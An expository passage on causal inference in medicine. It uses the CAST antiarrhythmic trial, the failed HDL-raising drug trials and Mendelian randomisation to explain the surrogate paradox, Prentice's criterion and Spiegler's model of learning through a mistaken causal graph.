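The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test the belief. The trial included the same two drugs and a third, moricizine. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms from them. The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 people to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent fall in sudden deaths.

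Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried the drugs openly on each patient. Patients entered the main trial only if one of the drugs removed at least 80 percent of their extra beats, and they were then randomly assigned to that drug or a matching placebo. The trial was meant to test whether suppressing the beats saves lives, so it needed patients whose beats could be suppressed. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this run-in by the end of March 1989, and 1,727 of them (75 percent) had been randomised. The investigators excluded anyone whose rhythm got worse on the drugs or who could not tolerate them. The remaining patients were therefore those in whom the causal chain from drug to suppression to survival was most likely to hold.

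The original design included a statistical test for benefit only. An independent monitoring board asked for a stricter standard of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm. In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, with the groups labeled Drug X and Drug Y. It chose not to learn which group was which, because the total of 22 deaths was only about 5 percent of the number expected by the end. These figures had crossed the boundary for harm, but late reports from the clinics would have changed them to 10 and 22, which would not have crossed it.

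By April 1989 the case was much clearer. Among patients on encainide, flecainide or their placebos, 33 on the drugs had died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, against 9 on placebo, a relative risk of 3.6 (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5). The board stopped both drugs with only 15 percent of the planned events recorded. The final figures, after an average of ten months, were:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
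|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests | 63 | 26 |
| Deaths alone | 56 | 25 |
| Arrhythmic deaths and resuscitated arrests | 43 | 16 |
| Arrhythmic deaths alone | 38 | 15 |

DeMets and Friedman's text gives 63 and 26 as deaths, but their table shows that doctors had revived eight of these people. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 95 percent of patients on placebo and 90 percent of those on active drugs were alive after one year, which is one extra death for every twenty people treated.

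### Why suppressing the beats was no reassurance

If the effects simply add up, the drug's total effect on the risk of death is

(effect of drug on beats × effect of beats on death) + direct effect of drug on death

The run-in measured how well the drugs suppressed abnormal heart rhythms, and the survival records seemed to show how much those rhythms raised the risk of death. Neither quantity depends on the drugs' direct effect on death, so doctors could become more confident as suppression improved without learning anything about that effect.

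The one-year figures give a rough idea of the size of the direct effect. Mortality was about 10 percent on the drugs and 5 percent without them. If suppressing the beats did nothing for survival, the direct effect was about five percentage points. The more suppression helped, the more harm the drugs must have done in other ways. For example, if suppression cut the death rate by 30 percent, from 5 percent to 3.5, the direct effect must have been 6.5 points to bring the total to 10.

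CAST can't distinguish between these two cases. Heart damage may cause both the extra beats and sudden death, in which case the beats are only a symptom and the arrow from beats to death is spurious. But if that were the graph's only error, the drugs would have had no effect on deaths. Because deaths increased, the graph also needs another path from the drugs to death, unless suppressing the beats was itself harmful.

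Doctors would not have noticed the problem in everyday practice. In CAST and its successor trial, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower rate of arrhythmic death than those whose beats were hard to suppress, or 34% lower after adjustment for other differences. To a doctor comparing these two groups, the drugs would have appeared to save lives.

A later analysis suggests how the direct effect may have worked. In *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995) counted each patient's first event, whether new or worsening angina, a non-fatal heart attack, or cardiac death or arrest. The totals were almost identical, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. Greenberg and colleagues propose that the drugs turned survivable episodes of ischaemia (poor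 blood supply to the heart) into fatal ones. They formed this explanation after the trial, but it would explain why counting extra beats on an ordinary day didn't reveal the danger.

The monitoring board let moricizine continue in a second trial, CAST-II. Deaths during the first trial's run-in had seemed high, but every patient in it had taken a drug, so there was no comparison group. In CAST-II, the investigators gave some patients a placebo during the two-week run-in. The final count for that period was 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo, and the board stopped the trial in July 1991. The original CAST comparison began only after the run-in, so it would have missed any such early deaths, much as the nurses' records missed women who were harmed soon after they started taking hormones.

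The manufacturers of encainide and flecainide removed milder rhythm disorders from the approved uses, as Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* reported. Flecainide still carries a boxed warning. The May 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning for patients like those in CAST but criticises doctors for extending it to other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, without direct evidence. A drug's direct effect on death may also differ between populations, particularly if that effect depends on ischaemia.

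### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves a marker, and a better marker is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment worsens the outcome. *Criteria for surrogate end points* defines a stricter version, in which the marker affects the outcome rather than only being associated with it. Even then, if the treatment's effect on the marker and the marker's effect on the outcome are both positive on average, the treatment's effect on the outcome can still be negative.

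*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways the paradox can arise. The treatment may have a harmful direct effect that outweighs its benefit through the marker. An unrecorded variable may affect both the marker and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the marker in one set of patients while the marker affects the outcome in a different set.

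This last possibility does not require a direct link. Suppose a treatment corrects a bad marker in 60 of 100 patients, who would all survive whether their marker was healthy or bad. In the other 40, the treatment turns a healthy marker bad, which kills them. Treating everyone raises the number of patients with a healthy marker from 40 to 60, but it kills 40 people. This happens even though 40 more patients would survive if everyone had a healthy marker than if everyone had a bad one. CAST largely avoided this problem because its run-in excluded patients whose extra beats increased.

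*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from work by Parast and co-authors, that together rule out the paradox. Let S be the marker and Y the outcome, both scored so that higher is better. The subscript 1 marks values under treatment, and 0 marks values without it.

1. P(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) and P(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s) both increase with s.
2. P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) for every s.
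3. P(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) ≥ P(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s) for every s.

The proof starts with the untreated patients' marker values and, at each value, replaces their chance of a good outcome with the treated patients' chance. By condition 3, this cannot lower the average chance of a good outcome. The proof then replaces the untreated marker values with the treated ones, which are higher by condition 2. By condition 1, this cannot lower the average either, and the result is the average under treatment.

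The heart-rhythm drugs easily met condition 2, and the survival records supported condition 1, at least for untreated patients. Condition 3 probably failed, because among patients with the same number of extra beats, those on a drug fared worse. But checking condition 3 requires outcomes under the treatment, and surrogates are used to avoid waiting for those outcomes.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice, who later worked on the comparison of the hormone trial with its observational counterpart, proposed the first formal test of a surrogate. Its central requirement is that once the marker is known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome:

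P(Y | S, X) = P(Y | S)

where X is the treatment. In practice, researchers predict the outcome from the treatment and the marker together, and check whether the treatment's coefficient disappears.

The weakness is that the marker and the outcome may share causes. Randomising the treatment does not randomise the marker, which researchers measure afterwards. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients who happen to have the same marker value is different from holding the marker fixed by experiment.

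An invented case shows how a marker with no effect on the outcome can pass. Let U be heart damage, S the number of extra beats and Y a score for the risk of death, so that lower values are now better. Suppose that

S = 10U − 5X and Y = 4U − 2X

The beats are harmless, since S does not appear in the equation for Y. But the first equation gives U = (S + 5X) / 10, and substituting this into the second gives Y = 0.4S. The treatment drops out, so the marker passes the test perfectly, but only because the coefficients for this drug happen to cancel. Now suppose that a second drug suppresses the beats equally well but raises the risk directly, so that Y = 4U + 2X. An analyst relying on the marker would forecast a fall of 0.4 × 5 = 2 in the risk score, when it would actually rise by 2.

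### How much a false chain can suggest

Relying on a surrogate means fitting the chain X → S → Y without having seen X and Y together. *Cheating with Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2020) derives the limit mentioned in the salt example. When treatment and outcome are uncorrelated, a chain with one marker can suggest a correlation of at most 0.5.

Let a be the correlation between X and S, and b the correlation between S and Y. The fitted chain implies a correlation of a × b between X and Y. If X and Y are in fact uncorrelated, they account for separate shares of the variation in S. The shares are a² and b², and together they cannot exceed the whole:

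a² + b² ≤ 1

Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, 2ab ≤ a² + b². Combining this with a² + b² ≤ 1 gives ab ≤ 1/2. The product reaches 1/2 when a and b are both 1/√2, or about 0.71, which makes the marker an equal blend of treatment and outcome. If extra beats were only a symptom, they would be roughly such a blend, because they would respond to the drug and separately reflect the state of the heart.

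In an earlier and longer version, *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (2019), the same economists give the result a geometric form. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and zero correlation is a right angle. The most misleading single marker splits the right angle into two angles of 45 degrees, and cos 45° × cos 45° = 0.5. With m markers in the chain, the largest false correlation is

(cos(90° / (m + 1)))^(m + 1)

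This gives 0.65 for two markers, 0.73 for three and 0.88 for nine. The result approaches 1 as the number of markers grows because the cosine of a small angle falls short of 1 by roughly half the angle's square. Doubling the number of steps doubles the number of shortfalls but cuts each to about a quarter, so the total shortfall roughly halves.

The same method works when the true correlation, r, is not zero. The starting angle is then the one whose cosine is r, and the limit for a single marker simplifies to (1 + r) / 2. If a treatment and survival have a correlation of −0.5, a chain through one marker can still give an estimate as high as +0.25.

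Eliaz and colleagues worry about "biomarker hacking", in which a company searches for the marker that makes its drug look best. They tried such a search on country data from the World Health Organization. Urban population and liver cancer deaths had a correlation of 0.05, but a chain through coal consumption suggested 0.43, with pollution as a plausible explanation. The false correlations were modest with ten candidate markers but approached the limit with hundreds. A researcher who names one marker before seeing the data is much less likely to approach that limit.

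### Using surrogates anyway

Waiting for data on deaths also has a drawback, because patients go without an effective drug in the meantime. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a guide for doctors in the journal *JAMA*, notes that trials using surrogate outcomes are shorter, smaller and statistically more powerful. It says a valid surrogate must correlate strongly with the patient's outcome and capture the treatment's whole net effect on it. The surrogate used for the heart-rhythm drugs did not meet the second requirement.

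Some surrogates have a good record. Regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence for a new blood-pressure drug because several classes of drug that lower it in different ways have also prevented strokes. These classes are unlikely to all have the same helpful direct effect, so the benefit probably comes from lowering blood pressure. Regulators also accept the amount of virus in the blood as evidence for HIV drugs. HDL cholesterol, which predicts heart attacks about as persuasively as extra beats predicted sudden death, has no comparable record.

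One way to look for a direct effect is to study patients in whom the treatment does not change the marker. *Informed decision‐making* describes the approach of the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin, who count a marker as a good surrogate only if the treatment has no effect on the outcome in such patients. The CAST investigators could not have applied this test, because they randomised only people whose extra beats had responded to the drugs. The test is difficult in other trials too, since nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment.

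Comparing many trials is more practical. Researchers estimate the treatment's effects on the marker and on the outcome in each trial, then check how well the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the outcome. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues report that VanderWeele judged this the most effective way to assess the risk of the paradox. Their work builds on measures by Elliott and co-authors, including the chance that a new trial will find benefit on the marker and harm on the outcome.

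A treatment that improves the marker can still do harm, even when effects on the marker and the outcome are highly correlated across trials. In an invented set of trials, the average effect is 1 on the marker and 0.2 on the outcome, with standard deviations across trials of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9. If a new treatment has an effect of exactly 1 on the marker, its expected effect on the outcome is 0.2, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.22, which leaves an 18 percent chance of harm. The effect on the marker would have to be about 1.5 to reduce that chance to 2.5 percent.

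Shafie Khorassani and colleagues add patient characteristics to the calculation, because a new trial with a different mix of patients can carry more risk than predicted from earlier trials. A drug with a new mechanism is a harder problem, because its direct effects may be unlike those of any drug in those trials.

US regulators deal with some of this uncertainty by making approval provisional. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, provided the company then runs trials to confirm the benefit. Companies often finished those trials late, and in December 2022 Congress let the agency require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval.

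## Raising HDL cholesterol: a link that was not there

Cholesterol doesn't dissolve in blood, so it travels in particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles can leave cholesterol in artery walls, where it builds up and may eventually block blood flow. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles can collect cholesterol from those walls and return it to the liver. Doctors therefore had good reason to think more HDL cholesterol would mean less heart disease.

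Population studies seemed to support this. According to the 2026 review *Unmet Cardiovascular Risk Beyond LDL-C*, the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, found that people with low HDL had more heart disease whatever their other risk factors, and many large studies confirmed it. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) pooled cohorts in which an extra 15 milligrams of HDL cholesterol per decilitre of blood (mg/dL) was associated with 30 percent lower odds of a heart attack. The pattern held even in patients whose LDL was already very low. Some older drugs that raised HDL had also prevented heart attacks, though they changed other blood fats too.

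Drug makers acted on this graph:

drug → HDL cholesterol → heart disease

As with the heart-rhythm drugs, the causal model linked the treatment to the outcome through a surrogate marker, here HDL cholesterol. The link from treatment to HDL was certainly real, since several drugs raised HDL a great deal. The link from HDL to the outcome is probably spurious, at least for the level of HDL cholesterol that doctors measure.

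### Six trials

The most powerful of these drugs block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL in exchange for other fats. Blocking it raises HDL and usually lowers LDL. *Unravelling HDL* reports that blocking CETP looked promising because people with inherited variants that weaken it had more HDL and less heart disease, and because one such variant was linked to exceptionally long life among Ashkenazi Jews.

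Pfizer's torcetrapib was the first CETP blocker to reach a large outcome trial. All 15,067 patients took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. In the torcetrapib group, HDL rose from 49 to 83 mg/dL, as *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports, and LDL fell by a quarter. In December 2006 the monitoring board counted 82 deaths on the combination and 51 on atorvastatin alone, and Pfizer abandoned the drug. The final analysis showed 25 percent more cardiovascular events and 58 percent more deaths with torcetrapib than with atorvastatin alone.

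Roche's dalcetrapib was a better test of HDL's effect because it raised HDL while hardly changing LDL. Its trial ended early for lack of benefit. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues reported in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that 12.9 percent of patients on Eli Lilly's evacetrapib had a cardiovascular event within about 26 months, compared with 12.8 percent on placebo.

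Niacin, a B vitamin that raises HDL at high doses, did no better. *Niacin in Patients with Low HDL Cholesterol Levels Receiving Intensive Statin Therapy* (Boden, Probstfield and colleagues, 2011) describes AIM-HIGH, a trial that tried to isolate the effect of HDL. Its investigators adjusted statin doses and added another drug where necessary to keep LDL within the same range in both groups. They also put a little niacin in the placebo so that patients couldn't guess their treatment. *Effects of Extended Release Niacin with Laropiprant in High Risk Patients* describes HPS2-THRIVE, a much larger trial that combined niacin with laropiprant, a drug meant to reduce flushing. This trial found no significant benefit and a 9 percent higher risk of death that could have been due to chance (P = 0.08).

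Merck's anacetrapib was the exception. In *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease*, Bowman, Hopewell and colleagues found that 10.8 percent of patients on the drug and 11.8 percent on placebo had major coronary events over about four years. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups.

A rough calculation shows how far these results fell short of what the graph implied. If each additional 15 mg/dL of HDL multiplies risk by 0.70, as in the population studies, then a drug that raises HDL by d mg/dL should multiply risk by 0.70^(d/15).

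| Drug | Patients | HDL gain over control (mg/dL) | Expected risk ratio | Observed ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | 34 | 0.45 | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | 12 | 0.75 | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | 58 | 0.25 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Niacin (AIM-HIGH) | 3,414 | 4 | 0.91 | 1.02 (0.87–1.21) |
| Niacin with laropiprant | 25,673 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.96 (0.90–1.03) |
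| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | 43 | 0.36 | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

The trials counted somewhat different events, and the lowest expected ratios are unreliable as exact figures because they extrapolate the population pattern far beyond ordinary HDL levels. AIM-HIGH is weak evidence on its own, because HDL also rose on placebo and the remaining gap of 4 mg/dL was too small to have much effect even if the graph was right. The other five results exclude the expected ratio.

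### A natural experiment

A drug trial tests all of a drug's effects together, whereas Mendelian randomisation uses inherited differences in a marker to test whether that marker affects a disease. At conception, chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives. The 2026 review *From Phenotype to Genotype and Beyond* compares this to random allocation in a clinical trial. People who inherit a variant that raises HDL should be no more likely than others to exercise or avoid smoking, so a difference in heart disease rates between the two groups is evidence about HDL's effect on the disease.

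The calculation has three steps. Researchers measure how much the variant changes the marker, measure how much it changes the risk of disease, and divide the second by the first. To see why this works, let G be the variant, X the HDL level, Y the risk of heart disease and U everything unrecorded that affects both X and Y:

X = d + gG + hU + e₁

Y = a + bX + cU + e₂

The unknown b is the true effect of HDL. Carriers have the same average U as non-carriers, so their HDL differs by g and their risk differs by b × g. Dividing gives

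(effect of G on Y) / (effect of G on X) = bg / g = b

The missing common cause that distorted the plain comparison in the hormone example no longer biases the result, and nobody had to measure or identify it.

Voight and colleagues applied this to a variant of the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6 percent of people carry the variant, which raises their HDL by 0.14 millimoles per litre (about 5 mg/dL), or 0.29 standard deviations. In population studies, each additional standard deviation of HDL was associated with an odds ratio of 0.62 for heart attack. If HDL caused this difference, carriers should have an odds ratio of 0.62^0.29 = 0.87, a 13 percent reduction. Among 20,913 people who had had heart attacks and 95,407 who had not, the observed odds ratio was 0.99, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.11. Odds ratios multiply, so converting this to a full standard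 deviation of HDL means dividing its logarithm by 0.29. The result, ln(0.99) / 0.29 ≈ −0.035, corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.97.

They repeated the test with a score built from 14 common variants that affect HDL but had no detectable effect on LDL or triglycerides (another kind of blood fat). The odds ratio for a one standard deviation increase in HDL due to the score was 0.93 (interval 0.68 to 1.26).

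A null result could also mean that the method or the samples were inadequate. Voight and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on LDL, which statin trials had already shown to be a cause of heart attacks. An increase of one standard deviation in LDL due to genes gave an odds ratio of 2.13 for heart attack, larger than the 1.54 found in population studies. One likely reason is that genes act for a lifetime. That makes the HDL result more discouraging for drug makers, because if decades of higher HDL did not reduce the risk of heart attack, a few years on a pill that raises HDL are unlikely to do so.

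Still, the expected 0.87 lies only just outside the interval for carriers, and the result for the score is consistent with a fairly strong protective effect. The 2012 genetic results rule out the full effect that population studies suggested, but not a weaker one.

### How the experiment can fail

The division gives the right answer only under three assumptions, which *RNA splicing and cardiovascular disease* states. The variant must affect the marker, must be unrelated to common causes of the marker and the disease, and must affect the disease only through the marker.

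The first assumption is easy to check, but even a real effect can be too weak to be useful. If g is close to zero, small errors in the numerator become large errors in the estimate. Using the endothelial lipase variant and only the six prospective cohorts, Voight and colleagues got an odds ratio of 1.28 per 15 mg/dL of HDL, with an interval from 0.46 to 3.61. That range is compatible with HDL more than halving the odds or more than tripling them.

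The second can fail because ancestry affects both genes and living conditions. If a variant is more common in a group that also has a worse diet, it will look harmful. Voight and colleagues adjusted for genetic measures of ancestry in their case-control studies and found no link between the variant and weight, blood pressure or diabetes.

The third assumption is the hardest to defend, because many genes affect more than one trait. If the variant also has a direct effect k on the disease, the division gives b + k/g instead of b. Of the 15 HDL variants that Voight and colleagues tested one at a time, six were associated with fewer heart attacks, but all six also changed LDL or triglycerides. An analyst who used only those six would have wrongly concluded that the old graph was correct.

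The same problem could hide a real benefit. Voight and colleagues found that the endothelial lipase variant changed only HDL, but *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* later used data on many more people and linked the variant to higher triglycerides as well. That side effect would hide the expected protection if it raised carriers' odds of a heart attack by about 15 percent, which is hard to rule out for one variant.

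Evidence from other genes makes such a coincidence less likely. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* describes Danish carriers of variants in the gene ABCA1 who had low HDL but no extra heart disease. People with a variant in another gene, SCARB1, had high HDL and more heart disease. If HDL were protective, each of these variants would need a separate side effect of the right size and direction to hide the protection.

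Variants in the CETP gene are the exception, since they do raise HDL and lower risk. But they also reduce non-HDL cholesterol, which is the cholesterol in LDL and the other particles that clog arteries. *Cholesterol‐lowering drug targets reduce risk of dementia*, an October 2025 genetic study of about a million people, reports odds ratios for heart disease per millimole per litre of non-HDL cholesterol removed. The ratio was 0.44 for CETP variants, 0.49 for variants in the gene that statins target, and 0.40 for variants in the target of ezetimibe, another LDL-lowering drug. If the extra HDL gave much protection of its own, the CETP figure should be clearly lower than the other two, but it falls between them.

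### Side effects and other cholesterol

The torcetrapib result alone was weak evidence that raising HDL doesn't prevent heart disease, because the drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. In 2007 the lipid researcher Rader thought these effects had probably contributed to the harm. In the causal graph, torcetrapib, like the heart-rhythm drugs, had a path to heart disease that bypassed HDL, and harm through that path could have hidden a benefit from raising HDL.

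ACC's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose most had lower mortality than the rest. This doesn't rule out blood pressure as the cause of the harm, because nobody randomised patients to a large or small rise, and those who reacted strongly may have been healthier to begin with. The size of the harm is a better argument against blaming blood pressure. *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out that a side effect would have had to cancel the whole expected benefit and then add the observed harm. By the figures in the table, it would have had to multiply risk by 1.25 / 0.45, or about 2.8, before counting any benefit from lower LDL. A five-point rise in blood pressure would normally increase risk by far less.

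The later drugs are a better test of whether raising HDL prevents heart attacks. According to *Obicetrapib*, a 2023 review, torcetrapib's side effects came from its chemical structure, and none of the later drugs had them. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib still did not prevent heart attacks.

Anacetrapib did reduce risk, by 9 percent, while raising HDL by 43 mg/dL. Even if the rise in HDL caused the whole benefit, that is only about 3 percent per 15 mg/dL, compared with the 30 percent that the population studies had suggested. HDL probably contributed little, because anacetrapib also lowered non-HDL cholesterol by 17 mg/dL. Landray and Bowman (2017), in *REVEAL*, plotted the benefit beside those of earlier statin trials, and it was about what a statin would have achieved with the same reduction in non-HDL cholesterol.

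Evacetrapib is harder to explain on this account, because it lowered LDL by about 30 percent but did not reduce cardiovascular events. The length of the trial may be part of the reason. Landray and Bowman noted that anacetrapib's effect seemed to grow in later years, and the evacetrapib trial lasted only about half as long as the anacetrapib trial. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* attributes the earlier failures to the individual compounds, and argues that CETP blockers work to the extent that they reduce apolipoprotein B, a protein found on each LDL particle. This explanation is reasonable, but it was proposed after the results were known.

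### Why no dose could have worked

Like someone who takes up basketball in order to grow, the makers of HDL drugs chose the wrong variable. If no path leads from HDL cholesterol to heart disease, then

P(heart disease | do(HDL = x))

is the same for every x. No dose can improve the outcome by way of HDL, and a stronger drug only moves the wrong variable further. Evacetrapib raised HDL almost five times as much as dalcetrapib did, and the result was the same.

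The regret therefore includes both the benefit patients might have gained from a drug aimed at a real cause, such as LDL, and the side effects some suffered without any benefit. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* puts torcetrapib's absolute harm at 1.2 extra cardiovascular events and 0.4 extra deaths per 100 patients. As with the heart-rhythm drugs, the extra deaths suggest that the graph left out a harmful path.

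An extra link often does little harm in simulations, but study after study overestimated the strength of this one because common causes were missing. Excess weight, smoking and inactivity all lower HDL and damage the heart in other ways. Researchers adjusted for these, but only as well as they could measure them. *CANHEART*, a commentary on a large Canadian study, raises the question of whether HDL is specifically a risk factor for heart disease. People with low HDL in that study also died more often of cancer and other causes, a warning sign which suggests that low HDL is largely a marker of poor general health.

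### Level or function

Some researchers think the drugs raised the wrong property of HDL. A blood test measures how much cholesterol the HDL particles hold, but not how fast they remove it from artery walls. The level can rise because the particles collect more cholesterol or because they get rid of less. The SCARB1 variant raises it in the second way, by impairing the receptor through which the liver takes cholesterol from HDL, so the cholesterol stays in the blood. "Raise HDL" is therefore an ambiguous intervention, and a drug that raises the level may not change how fast HDL removes cholesterol from artery walls, or may even slow it.

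On this view, the graph needs separate variables for HDL's level and its function, with an arrow to heart disease only from function. People whose HDL removes more cholesterol from cells in laboratory tests do have less coronary disease. Voight and colleagues warned that this correlation, like the earlier one between HDL level and heart disease, might not be causal.

The most direct trial so far, AEGIS-II, did not show a clear benefit. It tested infusions of apolipoprotein A-I, the main protein in HDL, which greatly increase the blood's capacity to remove cholesterol from cells. Among 18,219 patients with a recent heart attack, 4.8 percent of those on the drug and 5.2 percent of those on placebo died of cardiovascular disease or had another heart attack or a stroke within 90 days. The hazard ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.05. Four weekly infusions may be too few to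 reverse decades of damage, so the result does not rule the idea out, but no trial has supported it.

Recent genetic studies give more support to the idea that HDL, or some types of it, protects against heart disease. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, a review from February 2025, describes studies in which genes for small and medium-sized HDL particles were associated with less heart disease, and genes for large ones with more. *(Apo)Lipoprotein Profiling with Multi‐Omics Analysis Identified Medium‐HDL‐Targeting PSRC1 with Therapeutic Potential*, published the same month, found odds ratios for coronary disease of 0.76 to 0.87 per standard deviation of various genetically determined HDL measures. In August 2025, *Elucidating the causal role of age of menarche, adiposity, lipid fractions*, which analysed several risk factors together, still described HDL as protective.

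These results depend heavily on the third assumption, because genes that change the size or content of HDL particles often change other fats too. PSRC1, the gene proposed as a drug target, for example, lies in a stretch of DNA where Voight and colleagues had found one of their strongest signals for LDL. The common version there raises LDL by 0.20 millimoles per litre, lowers HDL by only 0.03 and goes with a 16 percent higher risk of heart attack. LDL is a more obvious explanation for that higher risk than HDL.

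Drug makers have substantially revised their causal graph for the newest CETP blocker, obicetrapib. In *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma, attributes the protection from low CETP activity to lower LDL, not higher HDL. *Safety and Efficacy of Obicetrapib in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2025 trial of 2,530 patients, had the change in LDL as its main measure. ConsultantLive reports that across this trial and a smaller one, the drug raised HDL by 140 percent and lowered LDL by 38 percent. Patients on the drug had fewer cardiovascular events, but only 123 people in the two trials had an event, too few for a firm estimate.

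On 21 September 2026 the European Commission approved obicetrapib for high cholesterol, making it the first CETP blocker approved anywhere. The company must submit the final results of an outcome trial, PREVAIL, as a condition of the approval, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). If the old graph were right, a rise in HDL of that size would prevent about four in five heart attacks. MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears* reports that the company designed PREVAIL to detect a 20 percent reduction in cardiovascular events and later enlarged it to detect 15 percent. The trial has about 10,000 patients, and its monitoring board expects to review interim results in the first quarter of 2027.

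## The dieter's dilemma: a mistaken graph fed by the agent's own actions

The drug makers' beliefs about HDL cholesterol had no influence on the population studies that misled them. But people often learn from records that their own choices helped to create. A wrong graph then affects what they do, which in turn affects how well the graph seems to work. In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, the economist Ran Spiegler (2016) models an agent in this position who has unlimited, accurate data and makes no arithmetical mistakes, but interprets the data through the wrong graph.

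In his example of the dieter's dilemma, a person is deciding whether to take a dietary supplement. The supplement removes a harmless symptom of a disease, such as an abnormal blood reading, and does nothing about the disease itself. The true graph is

supplement → symptom ← disease

The person thinks that the symptom causes the disease, and so reverses the second link:

supplement → symptom → disease

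This graph has the same shape as the doctors' graph for the heart-rhythm drugs, but here the person produces the data by taking or skipping the supplement.

### The numbers

Suppose that the person is ill half the time, with or without the supplement, and that the symptom appears only when the person is ill and has skipped it. Being ill costs 1 and the supplement costs 0.3, so the best policy is never to take it. Suppose also that the person has so far taken it in 600 periods out of 900:

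| | Ill, with symptom | Ill, no symptom | Healthy, no symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement (600 periods) | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| No supplement (300 periods) | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The person estimates the two links in their graph from these records. Skipping the supplement brings on the symptom half the time, and taking it prevents the symptom completely. The person was ill in all 150 periods with the symptom, but in only 300 of the 750 periods without it, or 40 percent. Combining the links, the person expects to be ill 40 percent of the time with the supplement and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70 percent of the time without it. The supplement therefore seems to prevent 0.3 units of illness, which equals its cost.

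The perceived benefit depends on how often the person takes the supplement. Let q be that frequency. Symptom-free illness occurs in a share 0.5q of all periods, and health in a share 0.5, so the chance of illness without the symptom is 0.5q / (0.5 + 0.5q) = q / (1 + q). The perceived benefit is then

0.5 × (1 − q / (1 + q)) = 0.5 / (1 + q)

Someone who has hardly ever taken the supplement sees a benefit of 0.5 and starts taking it. When the person falls ill while taking it, the symptom is absent, so the correlation between symptom and disease weakens with use and the perceived benefit falls towards 0.25. That is below the price of 0.3, so a constant user cuts back. If q is the fraction of periods in which the person takes the supplement, the perceived benefit equals the price when 0.5 / (1 + q) = 0.3, which gives q = 2/3. The true benefit is always zero, so the person's regret is 2/3 × 0.3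 = 0.2 per period.

In *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, Spiegler (2017) gives the balancing frequency for a supplement that costs k as (1 − 2k) / (2k), when k is between 0.25 and 0.5. Regret is this frequency times k, or 0.5 − k, so within that range a cheaper supplement does more damage because the person takes it much more often. Regret is highest when k is 0.25, where it is also 0.25. It could have come close to 0.5 if the person had always relied on records from before the first dose. Feedback from the person's own actions therefore lowers the worst-case regret, but it never leads them to stop taking the supplement.

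Unlike the ministry in the job-training example, which was disappointed when only 40 percent found work instead of 58 percent, the dieter gets no warning that the graph is wrong. The forecasts of 40 percent and 70 percent, weighted by how often each applies, average to 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 50 percent, which is how often the person is actually ill. Ambuehl and colleagues report a later theorem of Spiegler's that explains this match. It shows that a graph without v-colliders, once fitted to the data, always gets each variable's overall distribution right.

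### Personal equilibrium

Spiegler calls the resting point at q = 2/3 a personal equilibrium. Behaviour is a personal equilibrium if every action the agent takes with positive probability looks optimal, given what the agent infers by fitting its graph to the data its behaviour produces. We don't need the concept for an agent with the correct graph, because its estimate of an action's effect doesn't depend on how often it takes that action.

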